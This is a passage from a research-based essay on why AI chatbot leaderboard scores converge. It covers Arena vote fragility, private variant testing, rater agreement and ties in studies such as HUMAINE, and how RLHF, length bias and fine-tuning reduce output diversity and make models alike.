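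Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 both scored 1,502 on the text board in November. On Arena's agent board, which ranks models by how they perform on longer tasks for users, Fable 5.2 scored 27.4% ±3 and Fable 5.1 scored 13.2% ±2.1. That score draws on signals such as whether users download the files a model produces, object to its work or have to correct it. The two models clearly differ in something that users respond to, but the scores can't show whether voters missed that difference in the chat answers or whether it appears only in longer work.

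Comparing the boards shows that a gap of only a few points on the text board is no evidence that two models are equally capable in general. It can't show which explanation is right, because the boards have different tasks and different visitors.

### How few votes decide first place

Close scores also make the order fragile, and removing just two early Arena votes changed which model ranked first. Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, found these votes by estimating how much the gap between two neighbouring models would change without each vote. They then removed the most influential votes, fitted the scores again and checked whether the models had changed places. This check confirms every reversal they report, although the search may have missed even smaller sets of votes that would change the order.

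Removing three votes was enough to change which models made the top five. The researchers also used GPT-5.1 to assess the two votes that decided first place, and it rated both as atypical of what most users would prefer. They ran the same check on other collections of human votes.

| Votes from | Removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
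| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions that its designers wrote to tell models apart, and experts judged the answers. The researchers suggest that this careful design made its ranking more robust, and it may have helped, but they also found that robustness depends on how far apart the scores are. MT-Bench covered only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and the first Claude, came from rival companies, while Arena's top two were versions of GPT-4 released a few months apart. A comparison between such similar models would probably have been fragile on MT-Bench too.

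The problem also affects basketball rankings, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the highest-rated team in NBA history. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, points out that a user may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. If two or three such votes decide which model comes first, she argues, nobody can assume that it will keep outperforming the others in real use.

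The percentages make the result look more dramatic than it is, because most votes on a board don't involve either of the top two models. In November, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon led by 7 points with 4,255 votes. Removing one win against an equal opponent would have lowered its score by about 0.08 points, so erasing the lead would have required removing about 85 wins. That is 0.001% of all votes on the text board but 2% of the model's own. Even so, the lead was within the margin of error.

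The top two models can be nearly tied even on a board with a wide range of scores. On the November front-end board, the first model would beat the thirtieth 74% of the time, but it led the second by only two points. Users can rely on that board to tell a top model from one much further down, but they learn almost nothing from it about which of the first two is better.

### Private tests before publication

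Everything so far assumes that a model's published score comes from an ordinary sample of votes, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues was often untrue. According to the paper, Arena let a small group of companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised a company's best score by about 100 points.

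Two effects can produce such a gain. The first is luck. If ten identical versions each receive 1,000 votes, random variation will put the highest score about 17 points above their true rating on average. In November 2026, an extra 17 points would have lifted the tenth-placed model on the text board to third.

The second effect is that the versions may differ in quality as voters see it, so the company finds one they like better. Luck accounts for only a small part of a 100-point gain at these vote counts, so most of it would have to come from real differences between versions. Voters then do prefer the published winner, and its score correctly measures their taste. But a rival that tests only one version may rank lower because it had fewer attempts at finding out what voters like.

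The researchers also placed several private versions of their own on Arena and reported large gains from even a few. They found that a company could gain an advantage this way when its versions were identical or differed only slightly.

Arena's operators disputed the accusations, The Decoder reports. How much the practice distorts a ranking depends partly on what happens after a model's release. If the site restarts the vote count, the part of the score due to luck disappears. If it keeps the original 1,000 votes and adds 4,000 new ones, an excess of 17 points falls to about 3. Neither procedure removes the advantage of having chosen the version that voters liked best.

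According to Stanford HAI's summary, the study also found that companies had unequal access to Arena's data, and that training on more Arena-style conversations improved results on evaluations derived from Arena. A model may therefore rank high partly because it was trained to suit Arena's voters.

Arena has since begun to sell AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' judgements, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). The service reached an annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026, eight months after its launch. The analyses give laboratories another way to learn what Arena's voters reward, though selling them doesn't prove that Arena favours its customers' models.

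If several laboratories use that knowledge to adjust their models to the same voters, the models' scores could bunch together even while the models remain very different at other work. Nobody knows how much of the bunching since 2023 happened this way, because laboratories rarely publish the scores of the versions they discard.

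## Rating studies: how far people agree, and when they call a tie

On Arena, almost every pair of answers gets a single vote, so the results can't show whether a second person would have made the same choice. Rating studies can measure this because several people judge the same pair. This matters most when two models each win about half the time. If raters agree on nearly every pair, each model is better on some prompts and people can tell which ones. If they agree no more often than they would by chance, they either can't see a difference or want different things from an answer.

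### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. Two people who choose at random between two answers still agree half the time, so statisticians subtract the agreement they would expect by chance:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, raters who agree on 70% of pairs score 0.4.

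Several statistics share this form but estimate chance agreement differently and fit different study designs. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) explains that Cohen's kappa is for two fixed raters who judge every item, Fleiss' kappa is for larger panels whose members may change, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic.

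Correcting for chance can greatly reduce measured agreement. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), people's ratings matched those of the two closest language models 79% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.34 to 0.44 between people and models. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of 62% to 68%. Chance agreement is that high when most items get the same rating.

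### Agreement in early studies

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. A separate group that had supplied none of the data agreed on 77.3% (±1.3 percentage points).

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Anthropic researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. They called this agreement poor and suspected that the sample was unusually difficult. They had chosen crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and had not screened them for agreement.

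The wording of the question also affects agreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately, then tried asking for one overall preference. Raters agreed less on the overall question, probably because they had to decide for themselves how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

| Study | Raters and question | Agreement | Corrected, if chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
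| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who supplied training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Other contractors | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, helpfulness | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, safety | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, overall preference | 61.7% | 0.23 |

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that people agreed 81% of the time when both had picked a winner, but 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third possible answer. The first figure comes from 479 comparisons. The second comes from 721, including 242 in which at least one rater called a tie. The two rates imply that both raters called a tie in only about a quarter of those 242, so these raters agreed far more about which answer was better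 than about whether the result was a tie.

An average agreement rate may also not show how agreement varies between pairs. Two raters would agree 73% of the time if every pair were fairly clear and each rater picked the better answer 84% of the time. They would also agree 73% of the time if 46% of pairs were obvious and they chose at random on the rest. In the second case, halving the share of obvious pairs would lower agreement to about 62%, even with the same raters working just as carefully.

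### When both answers are good or nearly alike

To test a reward model on better answers, Bai and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which both answers scored above a threshold. The reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices less accurately as they raised the threshold. They give three possible reasons: telling sophisticated answers apart takes more ability, the training data contained few very good answers, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. They expected diminishing returns from further RLHF once a model's answers were good enough.

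*Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, gives figures for close pairs. Meta's contractors chose between two answers and marked how much better their choice was. Meta then trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table shows how often each predicted the contractors' choices on new comparisons.

| Contractor's judgement of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
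|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

In the last row, the reward models did little better than chance. The contractors may have chosen almost at random, or the reward models may have missed the reasons for their choices. Touvron and colleagues report that contractors also agreed with each other less when answers were similar, which suggests that the choices themselves were less consistent.

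Developers have tended to leave ties and close comparisons out of training or give them less influence. Bai and colleagues dropped ties, as Ouyang's team did, along with every comparison in which the rater chose the weakest available preference. Meta kept close pairs but trained its reward models to score answers further apart when contractors had found them clearly different. These choices are sensible when most pairs are easy to judge, but they leave a reward model with little training on the close comparisons that become common as models converge.

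Meta also had three people judge each comparison between its finished models and their rivals, on about 4,000 prompts. The largest Llama 2 model beat ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and tied on 31.5%, so it won 52.6% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Reliably detecting a preference that small takes about 4,000 votes, not counting ties.

Touvron and colleagues measured agreement among the three raters using Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected statistic. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and was lower for evenly matched models, such as Llama 2 and ChatGPT, and higher where one model clearly won.

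Part of that difference comes from the statistic. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends Gwet's AC2 because it stays steadier than other measures when raters use some categories much more than others. But if raters ignored the answers and picked model A 85% of the time in a two-way choice, AC2 would still be about 0.66, while Cohen's kappa would be 0. The lower values for close models therefore don't prove that raters found individual pairs harder to judge, though Meta's results by strength of preference suggest they did.

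### HUMAINE's design and ranking

The most complete data on ties come from HUMAINE, an ongoing study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports its first results, from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who compared 28 models.

Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two anonymous models side by side, sending every message to both. Participants had to send at least three messages before picking a winner or calling a tie on each of four dimensions and overall. A typical session took 15 minutes. The researchers had derived the dimensions from a pilot study in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities, many of which were correlated.

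The sample is more representative than Arena's. The researchers recruited people from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match census data. Their statistical model extends Bradley–Terry with a term for ties and adjustments for how each group's preferences differ from the average.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and a version of DeepSeek-V3 came second. Below them, the intervals of Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3 overlapped closely, and many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Even with better sampling and longer conversations, the scores still bunched together as they do on Arena.

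When scores are this close, small differences between groups can change the order. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places. Yet Prolific's June 2026 update, *The State of HUMAINE*, finds that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge. A slight difference across thousands of people can still move a model several places when its neighbours' scores are nearly equal.

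### Ties on trust and on the overall result

Participants called a tie in only 10% of overall judgements but in 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety.

| Dimension | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
| Task performance and reasoning | 32% to 39%, depending on age |
| Interaction fluidity | Between task performance and style |
| Communication style | 17% to 20%, depending on age |
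| Overall winner | 10% |

Detecting a 56% preference takes 731 decisive votes. Given the tie rates, collecting that many would take about 810 comparisons on the overall question and about 2,090 on trust. Each of the 28 models took part in roughly 1,700 comparisons. By the same rule as for Arena's scores, that gives a 95% interval of about ±17 points on the overall question and about ±28 points on trust.

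The models may have been about equally trustworthy, but most participants never tested this. Information seeking made up 71.5% of conversations, and someone who asks for a recipe learns little about how a model handles a dangerous request. Health was the most common topic, at 12.9%, and a rater may need medical knowledge to tell which health answer to trust. Petrova and colleagues accept that convergence is possible, but conclude that open conversation is a poor way to compare safety. They propose using scenarios designed to reveal differences.

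A low tie rate is only partial evidence that ratings can distinguish models, though the HUMAINE paper treats it as a sign of discriminating power. Ties waste judgements, but a rater who picks winners by coin toss never calls a tie and still can't separate any two models. The 10% tie rate shows that people were willing to name an overall winner. Checking whether they agreed on the winner would require several people to judge the same conversation, and each HUMAINE participant held a separate one.

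People rarely call a tie when asked which response is better overall, but the *Safe RLHF* figures suggest that they agree less on this question than on narrower ones. Narrower questions can raise agreement if the conversation contains something relevant to judge, but otherwise people mostly answer them with ties.

### Why predictions of votes stop at 66%

The June 2026 update covers 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 decisive votes. Prolific used features of each conversation, such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model, to predict which model the participant would choose. The predictions were right about 66% of the time.

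Several attempts to do better failed:

- Numerical summaries of the text's meaning did worse, at about 59%.
- An LLM judge that read both answers side by side changed accuracy by about one point, even when it also saw the participant's earlier reasoning.
- Sorting participants into hidden groups with different tastes gave no improvement.
- A language model studied past choices and proposed new features, such as whether an answer commits to a recommendation. When Prolific scored these features without showing which answer had won, they made predictions 1.4 points worse.

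The language model could always give a convincing reason for a choice it already knew, but those reasons did not help it predict new choices. This last failure is a reason to be cautious about explanations of votes.

Prediction was easy when one answer was clearly better and hard when the two were close. Prolific says that the remaining third could be either a real signal that its methods can't extract or inconsistency in each person's own judgments. To find out, it plans a test–retest study in which the same people judge the same comparisons twice.

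The study could test whether predictors are limited to 66% accuracy because people choose partly at random. If they are, and all pairs are equally uncertain, a person who repeats a comparison will make the same choice about 55% of the time. If instead 32% of pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses, the person will make the same choice 66% of the time. A repeat rate between 55% and 66% would therefore support random choice as the explanation. A rate of 90% would mean that people have stable reasons that the predictors miss, and a perfect predictor could then be right about 95% of the time.

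A single underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in participants' five ratings. Prolific thinks the closeness to 66% is probably no coincidence, but the two percentages measure different things. If people picked an overall winner at random and then marked the four dimensions to match, one factor would explain nearly all the variation in the ratings, but nobody could predict the choices.

Even if raters usually made the same choice when shown a pair again, that would not show that they were judging quality. One person may consistently prefer short answers and another long ones. To separate shared standards from personal taste, a study needs many people's votes on the same pair.

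### What a tie reveals about two models

Ranking systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally strong, and move their scores closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ties depend more on the question than on whether the models are equally strong. Two models are likely to tie on a very easy question because both answer it well, even if one is much better at harder questions.

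They tested this on three sets of votes from Arena, covering text chat (106,000 votes), search (24,000) and images (30,000). Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. For each of four rating systems, the researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current scores and updating the scores afterward. They then repeated the process without updating the scores after ties.

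Ignoring ties improved the predictions slightly but consistently, even though the outcomes to be predicted still included ties. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. For a Bradley–Terry system on the search votes, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain came from dropping ties in particular.

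The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on scales from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If the usual tie rate is 35%, the rate on these prompts would be about 48%. Between the extremes of each scale, neither rating made a clear difference to the tie rate.

The gap between two models' scores had little effect on how often raters called a tie. Ties were slightly less common only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence that a tie doesn't show that two models are equally able.

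This last result is less surprising than it seems. The formula for ties in HUMAINE's statistical model assumes that equal models tie most often:

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

Here ν sets how readily people call ties, and η is half the log odds that one model beats the other in a decisive vote. If equal models tie 35% of the time, the formula gives a tie rate of 34% for models 100 points apart and 31.5% for models 200 points apart. So even if ties depend on how evenly matched the models are, tie rates should barely change across most leaderboard gaps.

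A single tie is weak evidence that two models are equally strong, because models 100 rating points apart tie almost as often as equally rated ones. Many ties across varied prompts show that people often saw no reason to choose, but this may reflect easy prompts as much as similar models.

Ties also depend on who is voting. In HUMAINE, the overall tie rate rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over, but individual habits mattered more than age. Prolific measured how well it could predict ties by the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen tie than to a randomly chosen decisive vote, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. The figure was 0.56 without a participant's history and 0.65 to 0.70 with it. A person's past votes helped predict whether they would pick a winner, but hardly helped predict which one. This fits the MT-Bench results,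 where raters agreed on winners much more than on ties.

### Shared indifference and opposed tastes

Two answers can tie because raters have no preference or because they are evenly split. One vote per pair can't distinguish these cases, and three votes seldom can. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 500 pairs of answers as part of the Infinity-Chat dataset. The answers responded to 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Raters could express a strong or weak preference or judge the answers similar.

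The researchers used Shannon entropy to measure how votes were spread on each pair. It is zero when everyone chooses the same option and highest when votes are split evenly among all the options. They also used a simpler disagreement score, which is one minus the more popular answer's share of the votes, counting each tie as half a vote for that answer. The table applies both measures to three invented sets of 25 votes, ignoring strength of preference.

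| Votes for A, votes for B, ties | A's share, ties split | Entropy in bits | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 25 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 13, 12, 0 | 52% | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 8, 8, 9 | 50% | 1.58 | 0.50 |

Neither the win rate nor the disagreement score can distinguish the three cases. The disagreement score is as high when every rater calls a tie as when raters split evenly. Only entropy distinguishes a unanimous tie from an even split.

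In the real data, the entropy of the votes was mostly toward the high end, and on some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. If every rater had called those pairs a tie, the entropy would have been zero. So for open-ended prompts, a near-even result often means that raters disagreed, even though different models frequently gave similar answers.

Disagreement doesn't prove that people have settled tastes. Twenty-five people who each picked an option at random would also produce high entropy. Strength of preference helps distinguish these cases, since strong votes on both sides suggest opposed tastes, while weak votes on both sides may mean that most raters hardly cared. Having the same people vote again would be a better test.

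The prompts also limit how far the finding extends, because Jiang and colleagues chose questions with many acceptable answers, where people have the most room to differ. Raters who compare two solutions to an arithmetic problem should disagree less if they can check the answers.

A ranking based on average preference gives two models the same score whether users are evenly split between them or don't care which they use. If half of users strongly prefer one model and half strongly prefer the other, a developer would please more users by letting them choose than by offering either model alone. If nobody cares, the developer can pick the cheaper model.

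### Preference and recognition

People might also be able to tell two models apart without preferring either. In HUMAINE, participants seemed to see different strengths and weaknesses in Grok 3 and Magistral Medium, even though the intervals around their overall scores overlapped. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance but eighth for style, while Magistral Medium ranked second for fluidity but twelfth for trust. Some of these differences in rank may be due to chance, because many scores were close.

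In a direct test of whether people can tell two models apart, a reader could study several labelled answers from each, then guess which model wrote each of 100 new answers. Random guessing would give about 50 correct, and 59 or more would be significant at the 5% level. HUMAINE and Arena instead measure which model people prefer.

Complaints from users are poor evidence that people can recognise a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model in August 2025, many users said they missed the older model's manner. But they knew about the change, so expectation and habit may have shaped what they noticed. A blind vote between the two models would hide the names but still measure preference, not recognition. If the vote split evenly, the voters might all have recognised GPT-4o and differed over whether they liked it.

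Blind tests also need to hide clues outside the text that could reveal which model wrote an answer. HUMAINE showed answers as the models produced them, and some participants commented on how slowly a model wrote. Someone could learn to recognise a model by its speed. A fair test would show finished answers and cover many topics, so that readers could not rely on a habit that a model shows in only one of them, such as opening every recipe with a compliment.

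If people could reliably recognise two models but split their votes evenly between them, the models would differ noticeably, but neither would be better liked. Even if people could not recognise them, the models might still differ in ways other than visible quality.

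## Training experiments: what alignment methods do to the differences between models

Controlled experiments show that post-training makes a model's answers to the same prompt less varied. Outsiders can't retrain the leading chatbots one step at a time, so it is harder to establish whether post-training also makes different companies' models more alike. Tests on finished models suggest that they have become more alike in general content and some formatting, but software can still tell them apart by their wording.

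The variety of a model's answers is separate from their similarity to another model's answers. A model that always gives the same answer has no variety, but it resembles another model only if that model gives the same answer too.

### How a small reward gap becomes a large one in behaviour

During RLHF, the training algorithm looks for the version of the language model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

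The reward is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) set β to 0.05, a value also used in earlier RLHF work.

The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two answers, A and B, this gives

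new odds of A = starting odds of A × e^(reward gap/β)

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and 56% of raters prefer A. The reward gap is the log odds of 56%, which is 0.24. With β at 0.05, the odds of A rise by a factor of about 124, and the trained model gives A 99% of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 69% |
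| 52% | 0.08 | 83% |
| 56% | 0.24 | 99.2% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 99.97% |

If β were 1, the trained model would give A 56% of the time, matching the split among raters. A small β turns a slight majority preference into near-uniform behaviour. The table shows the formula's results for training that reaches its optimum. Real training usually stops earlier, and some developers rescale the rewards, so actual models change less predictably.

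### When the same process pulls models together

Suppose two companies start with models that each give answers A and B equally often. Before RLHF, the two models give the same answer half the time. If 56% of each company's raters prefer A, both models give A almost always after RLHF, and their answers match 98% of the time. If 56% of the second company's raters prefer B instead, the answers match less than 2% of the time. RLHF amplifies the preferences the reward model has learned, so it makes rival models alike only where their developers reward the same things.

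There are good reasons to expect aligned models to resemble each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all asked their raters to judge helpfulness and either harmlessness or safety. Reward models may then learn to reward the same easily visible features, such as length. The starting models are also similar, because they were trained on much of the same public text and often on each other's answers.

### Variety before and after RLHF

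Kirk and colleagues ran the clearest test of how RLHF affects a single model. They first trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used it for RLHF. For a second task, following general instructions, they used models that another team had trained in much the same way.

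They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured variety in three ways. They counted distinct sequences of words and compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning and are similar for texts with similar meanings. They also used a language model to check how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied each other.

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to a single prompt. It also made answers to different prompts more alike on some measures, but to a lesser extent. But the RLHF models did better than the fine-tuned ones, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. This evaluation used GPT-4 in place of human raters.

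Each RLHF model started as the fine-tuned model it was compared with, so this experiment shows that RLHF caused the loss of variety. It doesn't test whether two companies' models become more alike.

### What the reward model learns to reward

RLHF can push different models towards longer answers. In another controlled experiment, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B models with three sets of preferences, and the models' answers became longer with each set. The preferences came from human raters of long answers (WebGPT), votes on a technical question site (Stack) and automatically generated conversations (RLCD).

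The researchers sorted answers into narrow length bands and compared rewards within each band to find out how much of the gain in reward came from length. In the WebGPT experiment, only 2% of the gain remained within the bands. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they were to a target length. The table compares the models trained each way with the starting model, using language models as simulated raters.

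| Preferences | Average length in tokens, before and after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The simulated raters' possible preference for long answers doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers kept the longest of every eight answers sampled from the starting WebGPT model, the kept answers won only 48% of comparisons, even though they were longer than those of the model trained with the length formula. Training for length while keeping the model close to the starting model must have changed something else that the raters liked.

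The reward models relied heavily on length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT training pairs so that longer answers had no advantage, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Two companies with separate raters could therefore both train their models toward longer answers without copying each other. The study changed the reward and kept the starting model fixed, so it shows that RLHF caused the change in length. It didn't measure whether the content of the models' answers became more alike.

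### Raters' liking for typical text

Raters may also favour answers simply because they sound familiar, which is harder to see than length. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They measured typicality by the probability a pre-trained model assigned to the answer's text.

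Typical answers got higher ratings. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 when the researchers measured typicality with a pre-trained model from Meta and 0.65 when they used one from the Chinese developer of GLM. Both estimates were clearly above zero. Their agreement matters for convergence because it suggests that similar answers are typical for models from different companies.

If several answers are equally good, the RLHF formula then raises each starting probability to a power:

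new probability ∝ (starting probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so common answers become more common. Suppose a starting model compares time to a river 60% of the time and to a thief 40% of the time. With γ at 5, the trained model uses the river 88% of the time. Two models that both started with these percentages would give the same comparison 79% of the time, up from 52%. If one of them had instead started with the thief at 60% and the river at 40%, they would match only 21% of the time, down from 48%.

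The value of 5 is invented. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token rather than for whole answers, so their estimates of α don't apply directly to the formula. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised, even when correctness ratings are equal. Their analysis shows that ratings contain a preference for typical text that could reduce variety. Measuring how much it reduces variety would require training the same model with and without that preference.

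### How much variety is lost before preference training

Some of the narrowing happens before a model learns from any preferences. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developer released copies from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and compared the answers' embeddings.

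The Think version learns to write out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The final stage is reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, such as rewards for correct mathematics. RL-Zero skips the first two stages.

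| Version | Change after fine-tuning | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the pre-trained model's variety. Fine-tuning reduced variety the most in both full versions, and reinforcement learning by itself reduced it very little. But RL-Zero's rewards did not come from human preferences, so its 93% doesn't show that RLHF preserves variety.

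The training data probably made much of the difference. Think was trained on answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained further on data from more sources, including several GPT models. It recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. This fits the idea that training on the answers of only a few models reduces variety, though the data sets also differed in other ways.

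Less variety can be an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes also loses the variety those mistakes provided. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on prompts with exact formatting instructions. In story writing, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of their variety, yet an LLM judge preferred their stories to the pre-trained model's more than 97% of the time. A rater who sees one story at a time would not notice the lost variety.

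Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that most of the repetition was already present after fine-tuning, both in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open family. They suspected that pre-training had created it. To test this, they fine-tuned a pre-trained Llama model on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which taught it the format of a metaphor without mentioning the test topics. The model then favoured one comparison for most of those topics.

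Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach the model unlikely metaphors. After one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt this metaphor and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. But a single example of a comparison it already tended to make made that comparison much more common. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a shared habit but not introduce one. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the training data repeated it five to seven times.

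If models' most common answers come from pre-training, raters' preferences can't be the main reason the models are similar, though RLHF may still make them more so. Fine-tuning also doesn't always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports cases in which fine-tuned models' answers were more varied than the data they were meant to match.

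The variety that remains after post-training also differs between model families. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped similar ones. Qwen3-14B's answers formed an average of 9.3 groups per question before post-training and 3.6 after it. Post-trained models from Meta and Mistral averaged 7.3 and 7.9 groups. The Qwen comparison suggests that post-training reduces variety, but the study didn't include pre-trained versions of the Meta and Mistral models, so it can't show how much variety they lost.

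### Two models compared at each stage

All of these experiments examine one model at a time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. The two models differ in pre-training because Tülu 3 builds on Meta's Llama 3.1.

The average distance between the embeddings of the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after the final stage (0 means the embeddings are identical). The models also came to share more exact phrases, but they differed more in their use of headings and in how they opened and closed their answers.

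This is the most direct evidence that learning from preferences can make two different models more similar in content. It is limited as evidence about RLHF because both pipelines use DPO, one institute developed both models, and similar training data could have caused the convergence regardless of the training method. A decisive experiment would train two different starting models once on the same preferences and once on different preferences, then compare the results.

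### How alike finished models are

Studies of finished models cover many more companies but can't separate the causes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, and the researchers compared the answers' embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction.

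In 79% of model-prompt pairs, the model's answers to the prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' outputs may explain the similarity, but the companies don't publish enough about their training for anyone to check this.

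These similarity scores should be compared with those of different answers to the same prompt, because any two sensible answers to a prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Answers to unrelated prompts score only 0.1 to 0.2, so comparing against them makes 0.8 look extreme. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reused answers from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

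Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of pairs in the original study. Models therefore repeat themselves more than the shared prompt alone would explain, though the gap is smaller than the first comparison implied. Two different ideas would score about 0.71, the lower end of the between-model range.

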